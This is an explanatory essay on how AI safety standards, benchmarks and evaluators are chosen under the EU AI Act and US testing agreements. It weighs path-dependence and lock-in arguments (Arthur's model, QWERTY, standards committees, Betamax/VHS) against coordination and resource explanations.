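# How AI safety standards, benchmarks and evaluators are chosen, and whether early choices concentrate decisions

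## What gets chosen, and who does the choosing

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or behaviour their developers did not intend. Companies and governments rely on standards, benchmarks, evaluators and expert panels to judge how safe a system is. Standards are written specifications for building, testing or managing a system. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Evaluators and expert panels are outside organisations and people who test models, check developers' claims or advise officials on the risks.

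A committee chooses one draft of a standard over another, a company decides which test scores go into a product announcement, and a ministry appoints one professor rather than another. Any organisation with the power to make such choices is a selecting body. In AI safety, these include standards committees, government offices and the AI developers themselves. Their choices come to affect many people who had no part in them, in a different way for each instrument.

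### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The European Union (2024), in its regulation on standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". Standards bodies draft and approve these documents through committees. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do this worldwide. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, handle the work on AI. They set up a joint committee for it, JTC 21, in June 2021.

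A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission traced this arrangement to 1985. Since then, EU legislators have limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, takes the same approach to high-risk systems, which are those in fields such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, where a failure could damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

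Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, providers of a high-risk system must manage its risks until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in an overview of European standard-setting, noted that a standard could specify who must make that judgement and how. In food safety, experts can often set a numerical limit, such as a maximum lead content, that any laboratory can check. Pouget and colleagues thought similar limits unlikely for high-risk AI, because the field is too diverse and lacks decades of experience with settled product types. They expected the standards to describe procedures that depend on expert judgement instead. Whoever writes those procedures therefore decides much of what counts as safe enough in practice.

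A harmonised standard acquires legal force when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The standard then carries a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities and courts presume a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The first standard to reach this stage for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management, which took effect on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within an organisation, covers a closely related subject, but following it gives a company no such presumption. The Commission found it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall aim differ from those of the Act.

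Even a cited standard is voluntary. Pouget and colleagues explained that a provider may ignore it and interpret the law itself, with the help of guides or legal opinions. But a provider that follows the standard gains the presumption of conformity, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must then show that the product does not conform. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to justify its own methods and cannot know beforehand whether an authority will accept them.

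The difference between following harmonised standards and not following them is even greater for biometric systems, such as face recognition, because a provider that follows them can avoid an outside audit. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out that article of the Act as legislators first adopted it, which lets a provider of such a system choose to assess its own conformity if it applies harmonised standards. Where no such standards are available, according to VDE, the German electrotechnical association, the assessment is done by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state authorises to certify products.

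Authorities can rebut the presumption, and under the wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* it extends only as far as the standard covers the legal requirement in question. If a committee leaves out a contested topic, companies have no presumption on that topic. Nobody can yet count how many AI providers will follow the standards, because the obligations for high-risk uses do not apply until 2 December 2027. The prediction that most firms will follow them is based on the firms' incentives.

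The EU's decision to delay the high-risk obligations supports that prediction, though. They were due to apply in August 2026, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU postponed them to give the harmonised standards and other support measures time to arrive. Legislators would have had little reason to wait for the standards if they had regarded them as an optional extra.

Article 40's presumption can also apply to general-purpose AI models, including frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time. The standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems. For frontier models, the EU has so far relied on a voluntary code of practice, which does not bring the same presumption.

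### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. It gains influence when people use it and report the results, without needing official approval. The more developers report their scores, the more awkward it becomes for the next one to leave them out.

The Massive Multitask Language Understanding test, or MMLU, shows how a benchmark can spread. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2020 with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. OpenAI reported its MMLU score when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google did the same for Gemini that December, so readers could compare the two scores. No law required either company to report them. MMLU measures knowledge and reasoning more than safety, but a benchmark for dangerous capabilities or harmful answers can spread in the same way.

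Benchmark builders choose the tasks, developers choose which scores to publish, and journalists and customers choose which of those scores to care about. The US government's AI testing centre also publishes assessments of individual models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. When a public body like this settles on certain tasks, other testers have a reason to adopt them even though no one requires it.

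### Evaluators and expert panels

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims. An expert panel is a group of named people whom a government or another body appoints to advise on or judge AI risks and tests. People can download a benchmark and use it, but an evaluator needs the developer's consent or a legal power to test a model before release, and a panel member must be appointed.

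The American testing centre gets its standing as an evaluator of some developers' unreleased models from agreements those developers signed with it. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. It was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release.

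An agreement can also change what an evaluator looks for. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the centre had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the priorities of the Trump administration. The centre's current remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The choice of evaluator therefore partly determines what gets evaluated, because a body with a national security remit will work on different problems from one with a mandate for, say, discrimination or consumer protection.

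Panel members are appointed. The European Commission, for example, selects the members of the EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts, which advises on enforcement of the AI Act. A panel's influence depends on what the appointing body must do with its advice, which may be a great deal or nothing.

### The main selecting bodies

The table lists the bodies that matter most for AI safety and what each of them selects.

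| Selecting body | What it selects |
|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (Europe) | Drafts European AI standards, including those that the Commission requested for the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (international) | Writes the international AI standards of ISO and IEC, which other bodies can adopt |
| AI Office of the European Commission (EU) | Reviews the AI Act standards before citation and supervises general-purpose AI models |
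| CAISSI (United States) | Signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, tests models for national security risks and helps industry write voluntary standards |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | Tests frontier models for the government and chooses which risks to study |
| TC260 (China) | Writes national cybersecurity standards, including security requirements for generative AI |
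| AI developers | Choose which benchmark scores to publish and which outsiders may test unreleased models, and send experts to standards committees |

These bodies' roles overlap, and one body's decisions can influence another's. CEN-CENELEC says JTC 21's tasks include identifying and adopting existing or forthcoming international standards, including those from SC 42. A decision in an international committee can therefore become a European one with few changes. CAISI works on guidelines and tests models, and it also has the task, alongside NIST staff, of securing American dominance of international standards.

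In Europe, the power to choose is split between those who write a standard and those who give it legal effect. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said that it requests the standard, monitors the drafting and decides whether to cite the result, but may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard fits the law. At the time, seven Commission officials were registered as counsellors in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit responsible for regulation and compliance. They could attend meetings and give advice but could not vote or draft.

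Their influence is greater than this suggests, because a committee that ignores the advice risks a refusal at the end. In February 2025 about a dozen officials went through all the draft standards for the AI Act and objected, among other things, to the level of detail of the technical requirements. The experts in the committee's working groups still wrote the drafts, and the national standards bodies still had the formal vote. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can also object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Article 41 also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" to replace missing or deficient standards, though it told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to do so at that stage.

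### Concentrated use and concentrated decision

Concentration is the degree to which a few actors or tools dominate. People who worry about it in AI safety often don't distinguish between few tools being in use and few people deciding which tools are used, though either can happen without the other.

Economists measure concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding up the results, which gives 1 when a single participant has everything and a figure close to 0 when many have small shares. Use and decisions can be scored separately. If every provider of high-risk AI in Europe followed the same standard, the score for use would be 1. If 25 national bodies with equal influence had agreed on that standard, the score for decisions would be 25 × (1/25)², or 0.04. If developers instead reported 20 different safety benchmarks equally often, but two companies with equal influence determined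 which 20, the score for use would be 0.05 and the score for decisions 0.5. Counting only the tools would therefore suggest that power is concentrated in the European case and dispersed in the benchmark case, when the opposite is true.

The numbers are invented, and real influence is much harder to divide into shares. Published test scores and certificates provide a public record of use, but there is less of a public record of decisions. According to the Commission, the online platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents lists only one affiliation for each expert, the national standards body that appointed them, so it does not show an employer or a paying client. Many countries may formally vote on a text that a handful of people wrote. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked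 to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Heavy use of one tool can be good, since models are easier to compare on the same test. Concentrated decision-making is harder to defend, particularly where the result has legal effect, and its causes are disputed. One possible cause is timing. Some actors are first movers, meaning they take part, publish or receive an appointment before their rivals do. JTC 21 first met in June 2021, two months after the Commission published its first draft of the AI Act and almost two years before the Commission formally adopted its request for standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had testing agreements with the US government 21 months before Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs.

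A claim that being early causes decisions to concentrate requires some reason to think that a different order of arrival would have put different people in charge. The current influence of early actors is not enough evidence, because they may also have the most money, the most specialists or the only access to the models, and might have had the same say if they had arrived three years later.

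## The case that early choices lock in later ones

Economists have identified one reason the order of arrival could affect who ends up in charge. Some tools become more useful as more people adopt them, so whichever tool gets ahead early becomes the sensible choice for later adopters, even those who would otherwise have preferred another. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events. Path dependence can lead to lock-in, where an early choice persists because switching has become too costly, even if another option would be better.

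In the strongest version of the argument, a few accidents at the start determine what everyone ends up using, even if all the participants are honest and well informed, make the best available choices, and are equally rich and well connected. If that is right, being early is itself a source of influence.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave this argument its best-known mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He had already worked through the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People choose between them one at a time, each when their old equipment fails, and keep what they choose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random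 order, so the next person is equally likely to prefer A or B.

An adopter's payoff from a technology is a fixed value, which reflects the adopter's own tastes and circumstances, plus a gain that increases with each earlier adopter of the same technology. The gain can come from experience, as when aircraft makers improve a design after seeing how it flies, or from compatibility, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more people own one.

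An adopter might value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and gain 0.5 for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. This adopter switches to B when it leads A by more than 4 adopters, because a lead of 4 exactly offsets the 2-point difference in value. In general, the lead has to exceed (a − b) / r, where a and b are the fixed values of the preferred and the other technology and r is the gain per earlier adopter.

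| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 3 | 5 | 11.5 | 10.5 | A |
| 3 | 7 | 11.5 | 11.5 | Either |
| 3 | 8 | 11.5 | 12 | B |
| 10 | 30 | 15 | 23 | B |

Now suppose the other half of the adopters value B at 10 and A at 8. While neither technology leads by more than 4, everyone follows their own taste, so each new adopter is equally likely to choose A or B. Once either technology leads by 5, both kinds of adopter choose it, and its lead grows with every new arrival.

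A and B each start with a 50 percent chance of taking the whole market. If the first three adopters all happen to prefer B, which occurs one time in eight, B's chance rises to 80 percent. Lock-in comes after 25 adopters on average, and everyone who arrives later chooses the same option.

Lock-in happens faster when the gain from each earlier adopter is large compared with the difference in tastes. If each earlier adopter adds 2 points instead of 0.5, a lead of 2 adopters is enough, and the market reaches it after an average of 4 adoptions. If each adds only 0.05, the lead has to reach 41, which takes 1,681 adoptions on average. Arthur derived his result for an unlimited supply of adopters and acknowledged that lock-in is not certain with a limited number. In AI safety, the adopters may be a few dozen national standards bodies or a handful of frontier developers. For lock-in to happen among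 so few, each early adoption would have to make a big difference to the next one.

The winning technology need not be the better one. Suppose everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 8, and each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of A or 0.5 to the value of B. The first person picks A, which raises its value, so the next person picks it too, and nobody ever tries B. After 100 adopters A is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 58 if the same people had chosen it.

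A large lead is also hard to reverse. With the original numbers, when B leads by 20 adopters, someone who naturally prefers A is 8 points better off with B. A subsidy for A of less than 8 would change nothing, and the subsidy needed rises by 0.5 with each further adopter of B. Arthur warned that a subsidy large enough to work could swing the whole market to A, so officials who want both options to survive have little room for error.

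The argument for lock-in does not hold if popularity makes an option worse. Hydroelectric power, one of Arthur's examples, becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, so later buyers turn to alternatives. In his model, technologies of this kind end up sharing the market in predictable proportions, whatever order adopters arrive in. Technologies that improve with adoption can also share the market if those gains eventually run out, since popularity then stops adding to the leader's advantage.

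Arthur left out some things that would strengthen lock-in and some that would weaken it. People who expect a technology to win have an extra reason to choose it, and he showed in the 1989 article that such expectations can make lock-in worse. He also assumed that nobody owns or promotes the technologies. In AI safety, companies and governments promote the options they prefer, so the early lead that Arthur attributed to chance may go to whoever spends the most to get it.

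### QWERTY and the dispute over it

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes had rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming. Remington took over production in 1873 and completed the layout now known as QWERTY. David estimates that there were little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines that avoided the jamming problem were already appearing, some with a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words. Even so, the industry was converging on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

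David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was developed on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typewriter was worth more to an employer if trained typists already knew its layout, and a layout was more useful to learn if many offices had it. Each QWERTY typist therefore made the next one a little more likely, as in Arthur's model. David also argued that this process was hard to reverse, because manufacturers could change their machines' layout cheaply but typists could not easily unlearn a skill. Manufacturers therefore adapted the machines to the typists.

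David concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise on "the wrong system". His main evidence that a better one existed was August Dvorak's rival keyboard of the 1930s. He reported that in US Navy experiments during the 1940s, typists who switched to it gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. He also cautioned that one story could not establish how much of the world works this way.

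The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They retold their case for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which describes how they eventually traced a Navy study comparing Dvorak and QWERTY training to the headquarters of a group called Dvorak International. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen by 75 percent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists received further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent.

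The Navy had measured the two groups differently, however. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but compared the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four, which hid some of their progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. They also found that Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war and had reportedly run the experiment himself.

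A later test favored QWERTY over Dvorak. Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State University professor, ran it in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, which manages the US government's supplies and property. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speeds on the Dvorak keyboard. When they trained further alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, the QWERTY group improved faster.

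Strong's typists had all learned on QWERTY, so his experiment is better evidence about the cost of switching than about the keyboards themselves, and a high cost of retraining is part of David's own explanation. But the experiment casts serious doubt on the Navy's ten-day figure, and without that figure David has little evidence that the market passed over a better keyboard. A 2009 laboratory test also weakens his case. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for cases in which participants stayed with an inferior product over time and found none.

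Some replies defended David. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic text searches to examine the keyboard's origins and concluded that its development was path dependent, as David and Arthur had argued. By 2025 Kay had become a critic of their account. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argued that QWERTY was close to the best possible layout for Sholes's machine. Neighbouring typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, so a good layout would keep common letter pairs apart. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, letter pairs with neighbouring typebars occur 146 times with the QWERTY layout, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak.

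Liebowitz and Margolis disputed that the market had ended up with a worse keyboard. Galbraith and Kay also disputed that accident had put QWERTY ahead, which is the more damaging criticism for anybody worried about concentrated decisions. If the winner was the best design for its purpose, it might have won in any order of arrival, and being early would explain little. Whether the result was worse matters less, because an early choice can be good and still give a few people a lasting say over everyone else. Arthur's example of clocks shows that path dependence can operate without a worse result. The hands of a clock made in 1433 for Florence cathedral ran anticlockwise, and that convention died out after about 1550, although neither direction is better.

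### Early information in standards committees

Timing can also matter when a committee agrees on one standard, rather than thousands of buyers choosing separately, as they did with typewriters. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied ISO and IEC, which together produce about 85 percent of international product standards, and the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules govern company accounts in more than a hundred countries. They argue that influence goes to countries whose domestic standards systems fit the international one, because their companies learn about new proposals early and enter negotiations with an agreed position.

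The advantage comes from how ISO and IEC committees work, settling the scope and main principles of a standard in the early stages and the details later. To save time, a committee cannot reopen an earlier stage unless the members reject the draft outright. Consensus means the absence of sustained opposition, and an objection only counts if it has a technical justification. A company that hears about a draft late may therefore find the decisions it cares about already made, and has to produce technical arguments against a text others have spent years refining.

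European countries usually have a single national standards body, organised much like ISO, which passes information down to companies and combines their views into one national position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, which treat news of international proposals as a commercial asset and share it only with their own members. No national body combines their positions. Büthe and Mattli use the term "institutional complementarity" for how well a country's domestic system fits the international one. They note that the fit may be accidental, since countries often built their domestic systems long before international standards became important.

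Büthe and Mattli (2010) tested the argument in *Standards for global markets* with their 2001–2002 survey of companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which drew 1,385 responses. More than 11 percent of European companies typically heard about a new standard during preliminary planning, compared with less than 7 percent of American ones. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a company could still influence the technical content, 83 percent of European companies knew about the standard, but fewer than 70 percent of American ones did. When asked why they had succeeded in changing a draft, 73 percent of American and 79 percent of European companies rated early involvement as important or very important, far ahead of any other reason.

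Money also affects who takes part. Companies usually pay for their experts' travel and time, so representatives of industry and of rich countries outnumber everyone else, and members of the OECD, mostly wealthy countries, hold the great majority of committee chairs and secretariats. But money does not easily explain the difference between American and European companies, which have similar resources. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of their book in The Regulatory Review, reports that American interests tend to prevail in accounting standards and European interests in product standards. If wealth decided the outcome, the same country should do well in both. According to Büthe and Mattli, American institutions spread information early and speak with one voice in finance but fail to do so for products.

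The survey is less conclusive about timing alone. Respondents rated "involvement (early)" as a single item, so their answers don't separate the benefit of joining early from the benefit of taking part at all. Büthe and Mattli found that company size made no difference to participation after controlling for other factors, but one of those factors was whether an employee had previously served on a standards committee, which may be more likely at large companies. The survey also covered industries such as chemicals, steel and medical devices, where products and test methods were mostly far more settled than they are in AI.

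### How early choices could last in AI safety

Arthur was writing about technologies in general, and Büthe and Mattli about industrial products and accounting. Applying their arguments to AI safety is an inference, and it works better for some instruments than for others. There are four main channels through which an early start could turn into lasting influence:

- **Drafts.** The first complete draft becomes the text that everyone else has to amend.
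- **Chairs.** The first members of a committee take its chairs and other leading posts.
- **Evaluators.** The first outside testers gain access to unreleased models and build up trust with developers.
- **Benchmarks.** The first widely used tests accumulate scores that make new models comparable with old ones.

Early drafts are the channel closest to Büthe and Mattli's argument. Anyone who wants to change a draft must notice the problem, propose other wording and persuade the committee, while anyone who is happy with it can stay quiet. Since JTC 21 may adopt international texts, the advantage of an early draft could carry over into European standards. That advantage is smaller when a body outside the committee can reject the resulting standard. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act, even though that standard had a head start of about three years over EN 18286.

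Chairs influence what a committee discusses and when, and Büthe and Mattli note that secretariats also give their holders opportunities to set the agenda. The first holders gain experience that makes them natural candidates for the next post. This could keep a small group in charge for years, depending on how long appointments last and whether newcomers can challenge incumbents. A committee can change its procedures on both.

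An evaluator needs the developer's consent, secure equipment, staff who know how to test the model, and enough of the developer's trust to be given commercial secrets. Much of the work to set this up only has to happen once, so a developer has good reason to keep an evaluator it already works with rather than start again with a new one. The American testing centre's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted a change of president, though with renegotiated terms. Credit rating agencies are an older example of evaluators that kept an early position.

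Benchmarks look most like Arthur's technologies, because every reported score makes a test more useful to the next developer. But developers can report many benchmarks at once, while Arthur's adopters had to pick one technology and keep it. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, because a test can no longer rank the leading models once they answer nearly every question correctly. A test's popularity probably contributes to this, since developers work to improve the scores that people watch. Both features make lock-in to any single test less likely than in the keyboard story.

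Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argued in *Making Intelligence* that AI benchmarks can create path dependence, and they compared benchmarks to intelligence tests for people. If a school gives more resources to pupils with high scores, those pupils will tend to do better later, and the test will seem to have predicted success that the extra resources helped to produce. In AI research, they argued, the kinds of model that score well can similarly attract money, researchers and specialised software, which raise their scores further, while other approaches fall behind for lack of investment.

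Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues found several ways in which the choice of benchmark affects which models appear to be best. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, a widely used language benchmark, involved matching sequences of text, which suits transformers, the type of neural network behind today's leading language models. Research communities also press their members to use the same tests as everyone else. Where no agreed tests exist, researchers have an incentive to choose tests on which their own model does well. Computer scientist Sara Hooker described a similar effect, in which some ideas succeed because they suit the available chips and software.

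Their paper argues from examples and does not measure how much any benchmark changed the course of research. GLUE may have helped transformers prevail, but transformers may also have been the better technology and might have won under most reasonable tests. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li similarly acknowledged that nobody knows whether Bayesian models, which are based on explicit probabilities, could match neural networks, because nobody has invested as much in them.

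## Two rival accounts: useful coordination, and unequal resources

Early winners may owe their position to something besides timing. Transformers, for example, may have won because they were the better technology. Two accounts compete with the lock-in account, in which the order of arrival decides which options win. In the coordination account, people settle on a few tools and experts because that is useful, and replace them once it stops being useful. In the resources account, whoever has the most money, the most staff and control over the models gets their way, whenever they arrive.

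Much of the evidence fits all three explanations. If a committee's founding members still hold its chairs five years later, they may have become hard to remove, they may be the best qualified people available, or they may work for the companies that can afford to send them.

### The case for shared yardsticks

In September 1999 NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter because its subcontractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, had not converted one set of figures from English units to the metric units used by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, use the accident to argue that agreeing on one standard may matter even more than choosing the best one. Scientists tend to consider metric units technically superior, but this error would also have been avoided if both teams had used English units.

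AI testers have a similar problem. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI developers, no technical standards exist for testing the capabilities of frontier models. Evaluators therefore design their studies differently, and their results are hard to compare. Even small differences matter, because a model's answers can change with the wording of a question or with its temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Repeating a test requires the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model. If two companies both report that their models fall below a danger threshold, a regulator learns little by comparing the reports unless the companies ran the same test in the same way. For this reason, the Forum recommends developing shared benchmarks.

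*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects. It reports that companies are unsure which standards and frameworks to follow, and which outside firms to hire to check their compliance. It also argues that consistent rules lower the barriers for new companies. That seems plausible, since confusing rules will hurt a start-up with one lawyer more than a company with a legal department. Concentrated use of one standard could therefore help weaker firms.

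The same experts may keep appearing on committees and panels because few people are qualified. The Forum reports that only a few outside organisations can test frontier models rigorously and securely. People who can draw out a model's full abilities and also know a field such as biosecurity well remain scarce. If a country has a dozen such people, its committees and panels will share members regardless of who was appointed first.

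The European Commission made a related argument in its reply to the European Ombudsman. It called industry's role in standardisation "central", because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise and because companies are the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, had asked for rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would shut AI providers out of JTC 21 and deprive the committee of knowledge it needs.

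These organisations all have a stake in the matter. The Forum represents developers, Google's charitable arm paid for the report by Faveri and colleagues, and the Commission needs companies to help it finish standards that are already late. Their arguments could still be right, and comparable results are needed whoever argues for them.

A more serious difficulty is that the Forum also values variety in methods. Its report notes that confidence in a model's safety increases when independent testers reach the same conclusion in different ways. It also warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. If every developer used that test, every score would contain the same error, and the scores would look more trustworthy because they were comparable. The need for comparison is therefore a good reason to share some tests, but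 not to rely on only one.

### Which early choices count as mistakes

Coordination would be much less attractive if it left people stuck with bad tools. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), argued that economists had exaggerated this danger by running together three degrees of path dependence:

- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left one day may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
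- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- **Third-degree:** people end up with a worse outcome even though a better one is, or was, both known and achievable.

Only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common, and argue that economists had used them to make the third seem plausible.

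The same benchmark could move from one degree of path dependence to another. Suppose researchers adopt a set of multiple-choice questions as a test for biological weapons risk, and nobody yet has reason to doubt it. If they later discover that it mostly measures textbook knowledge, their original choice was second-degree path dependence, regrettable but reasonable given what they knew. The path dependence becomes third-degree if an affordable replacement exists, testers know about it, and they keep using the old questions because everyone else does.

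Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of switching, and of getting everyone to switch together, when they judge whether a better option is affordable. If that cost exceeds the benefit, they do not regard staying with the old choice as an error. This sets a high bar for critics of early choices, who must show both that a better option exists and that somebody could have brought it about at a reasonable cost.

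Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that many cases would meet that bar, since an avoidable mistake gives somebody a reason to fix it. The owner of a promising building site, for example, can offer the first firms cheap leases and recover the money when later arrivals push up rents. The owner of a technology can do the same with early adopters.

In the previous section's example of a worse technology winning, the owner of the better one could change the outcome for only 5 points. Everyone initially valued A at 10 and B at 8, and each adopter added 0.1 to the value of A or 0.5 to the value of B. A hundred adopters would get 1,495 points in total from A and 3,275 from B, but the first person chooses A and everyone follows. An owner of B could prevent this by paying the first four adopters 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points to make up the difference in value. B would then be as attractive as A, and a fifth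 adopter of B would raise it above A.

The owner of B has to pay more if it waits. After 100 people have adopted A, A is worth 20 points to the next person, and the owner of B would have to make 24 payments totalling 150 points, thirty times as much as if it had not waited. The payments would still be worth making, because the next hundred adopters would get 3,275 points from B and only 2,495 from A.

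Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the home video recorder. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. JVC's rival VHS format used a larger cassette that held more tape. When RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, it advertised four hours of recording, twice as long as Betamax offered. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

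Beta had a two-year lead but still lost to VHS, which consumers preferred. Some economists had cited this contest as an example of lock-in to the worse product, because many people believed that Beta had the better picture. But Consumer Reports compared the two formats four times and preferred VHS twice, Beta once and neither once.

The case doesn't entirely rule out the resources account, because VHS also had wealthy backers, RCA and JVC's parent company, Matsushita. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the two sides matched each other closely on price and promotion, which leaves recording time as the main difference.

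### Who would do the correcting

JVC and Matsushita spent heavily on VHS because they expected to earn the money back. It is harder to see who would make a similar investment in AI safety tests. A stricter test mainly benefits members of the public, who do not buy tests. The designer of a better test can rarely charge the people it protects, and the developers who would have to use it may prefer the test on which their models already do well. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument works best where the people who gain from a correction can find each other and pay for it.

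Railways show what can happen when nobody can pay on everyone's behalf. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, new railways nearly always copied the gauge (the distance between the rails) of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favoured another. Companies were then reluctant to change the gauge of existing lines unless their neighbours did too. Each company's decision was sensible on its own, but any correction needed somebody to organise all of them.

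The Commission can do some of that organising for European AI standards. It used to rely on outside consultants to check finished drafts for many kinds of products, and they often found faults so late that the Commission had to reject the text or ask for revisions. For AI, it has its own reviewers, and officials attend the committee's meetings to catch problems earlier. The Commission's refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act is the best evidence so far that a body outside the committee can overrule an early choice.

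But the Commission checks whether a standard satisfies the law, not whether a different standard would have been better. Its checklist requires, for instance, that tests be reproducible and that the text leave no room for arbitrary choices. A draft that meets these conditions would pass even if it suited the companies whose experts wrote it. Member states and the European Parliament can likewise object only that a standard fails to satisfy the legal requirements it covers.

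Rejecting a draft standard would also cause further delay. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about delays in JTC 21 and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The same committee would write the replacement unless the Commission decided to write its own specifications. Officials who need the standards soon therefore have a reason to accept one that is merely adequate.

Benchmarks and private evaluators have no equivalent of the Commission. Developers often have a commercial reason to abandon a test that has become too easy, since a test that every model passes no longer helps them advertise. They have much less reason to abandon one that is too lenient about safety, and may even want to keep an evaluator that misses problems.

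Coordination and lock-in also involve the same behaviour. Faveri and colleagues point out that an organisation writing new rules must either write something distinct or copy existing rules. Copying makes the rules simpler for everyone but "further ingrains" the old ones. Observers who see standards bodies adopt the same text can't tell whether this is useful agreement or a loss of alternatives until they see what happens when a better text appears.

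### When the parties agree on the need for a standard but not on its terms

Liebowitz and Margolis count one outcome as better than another if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do. A standard can pass this test even if the people who wrote it get most of the benefit and most of the say in later revisions.

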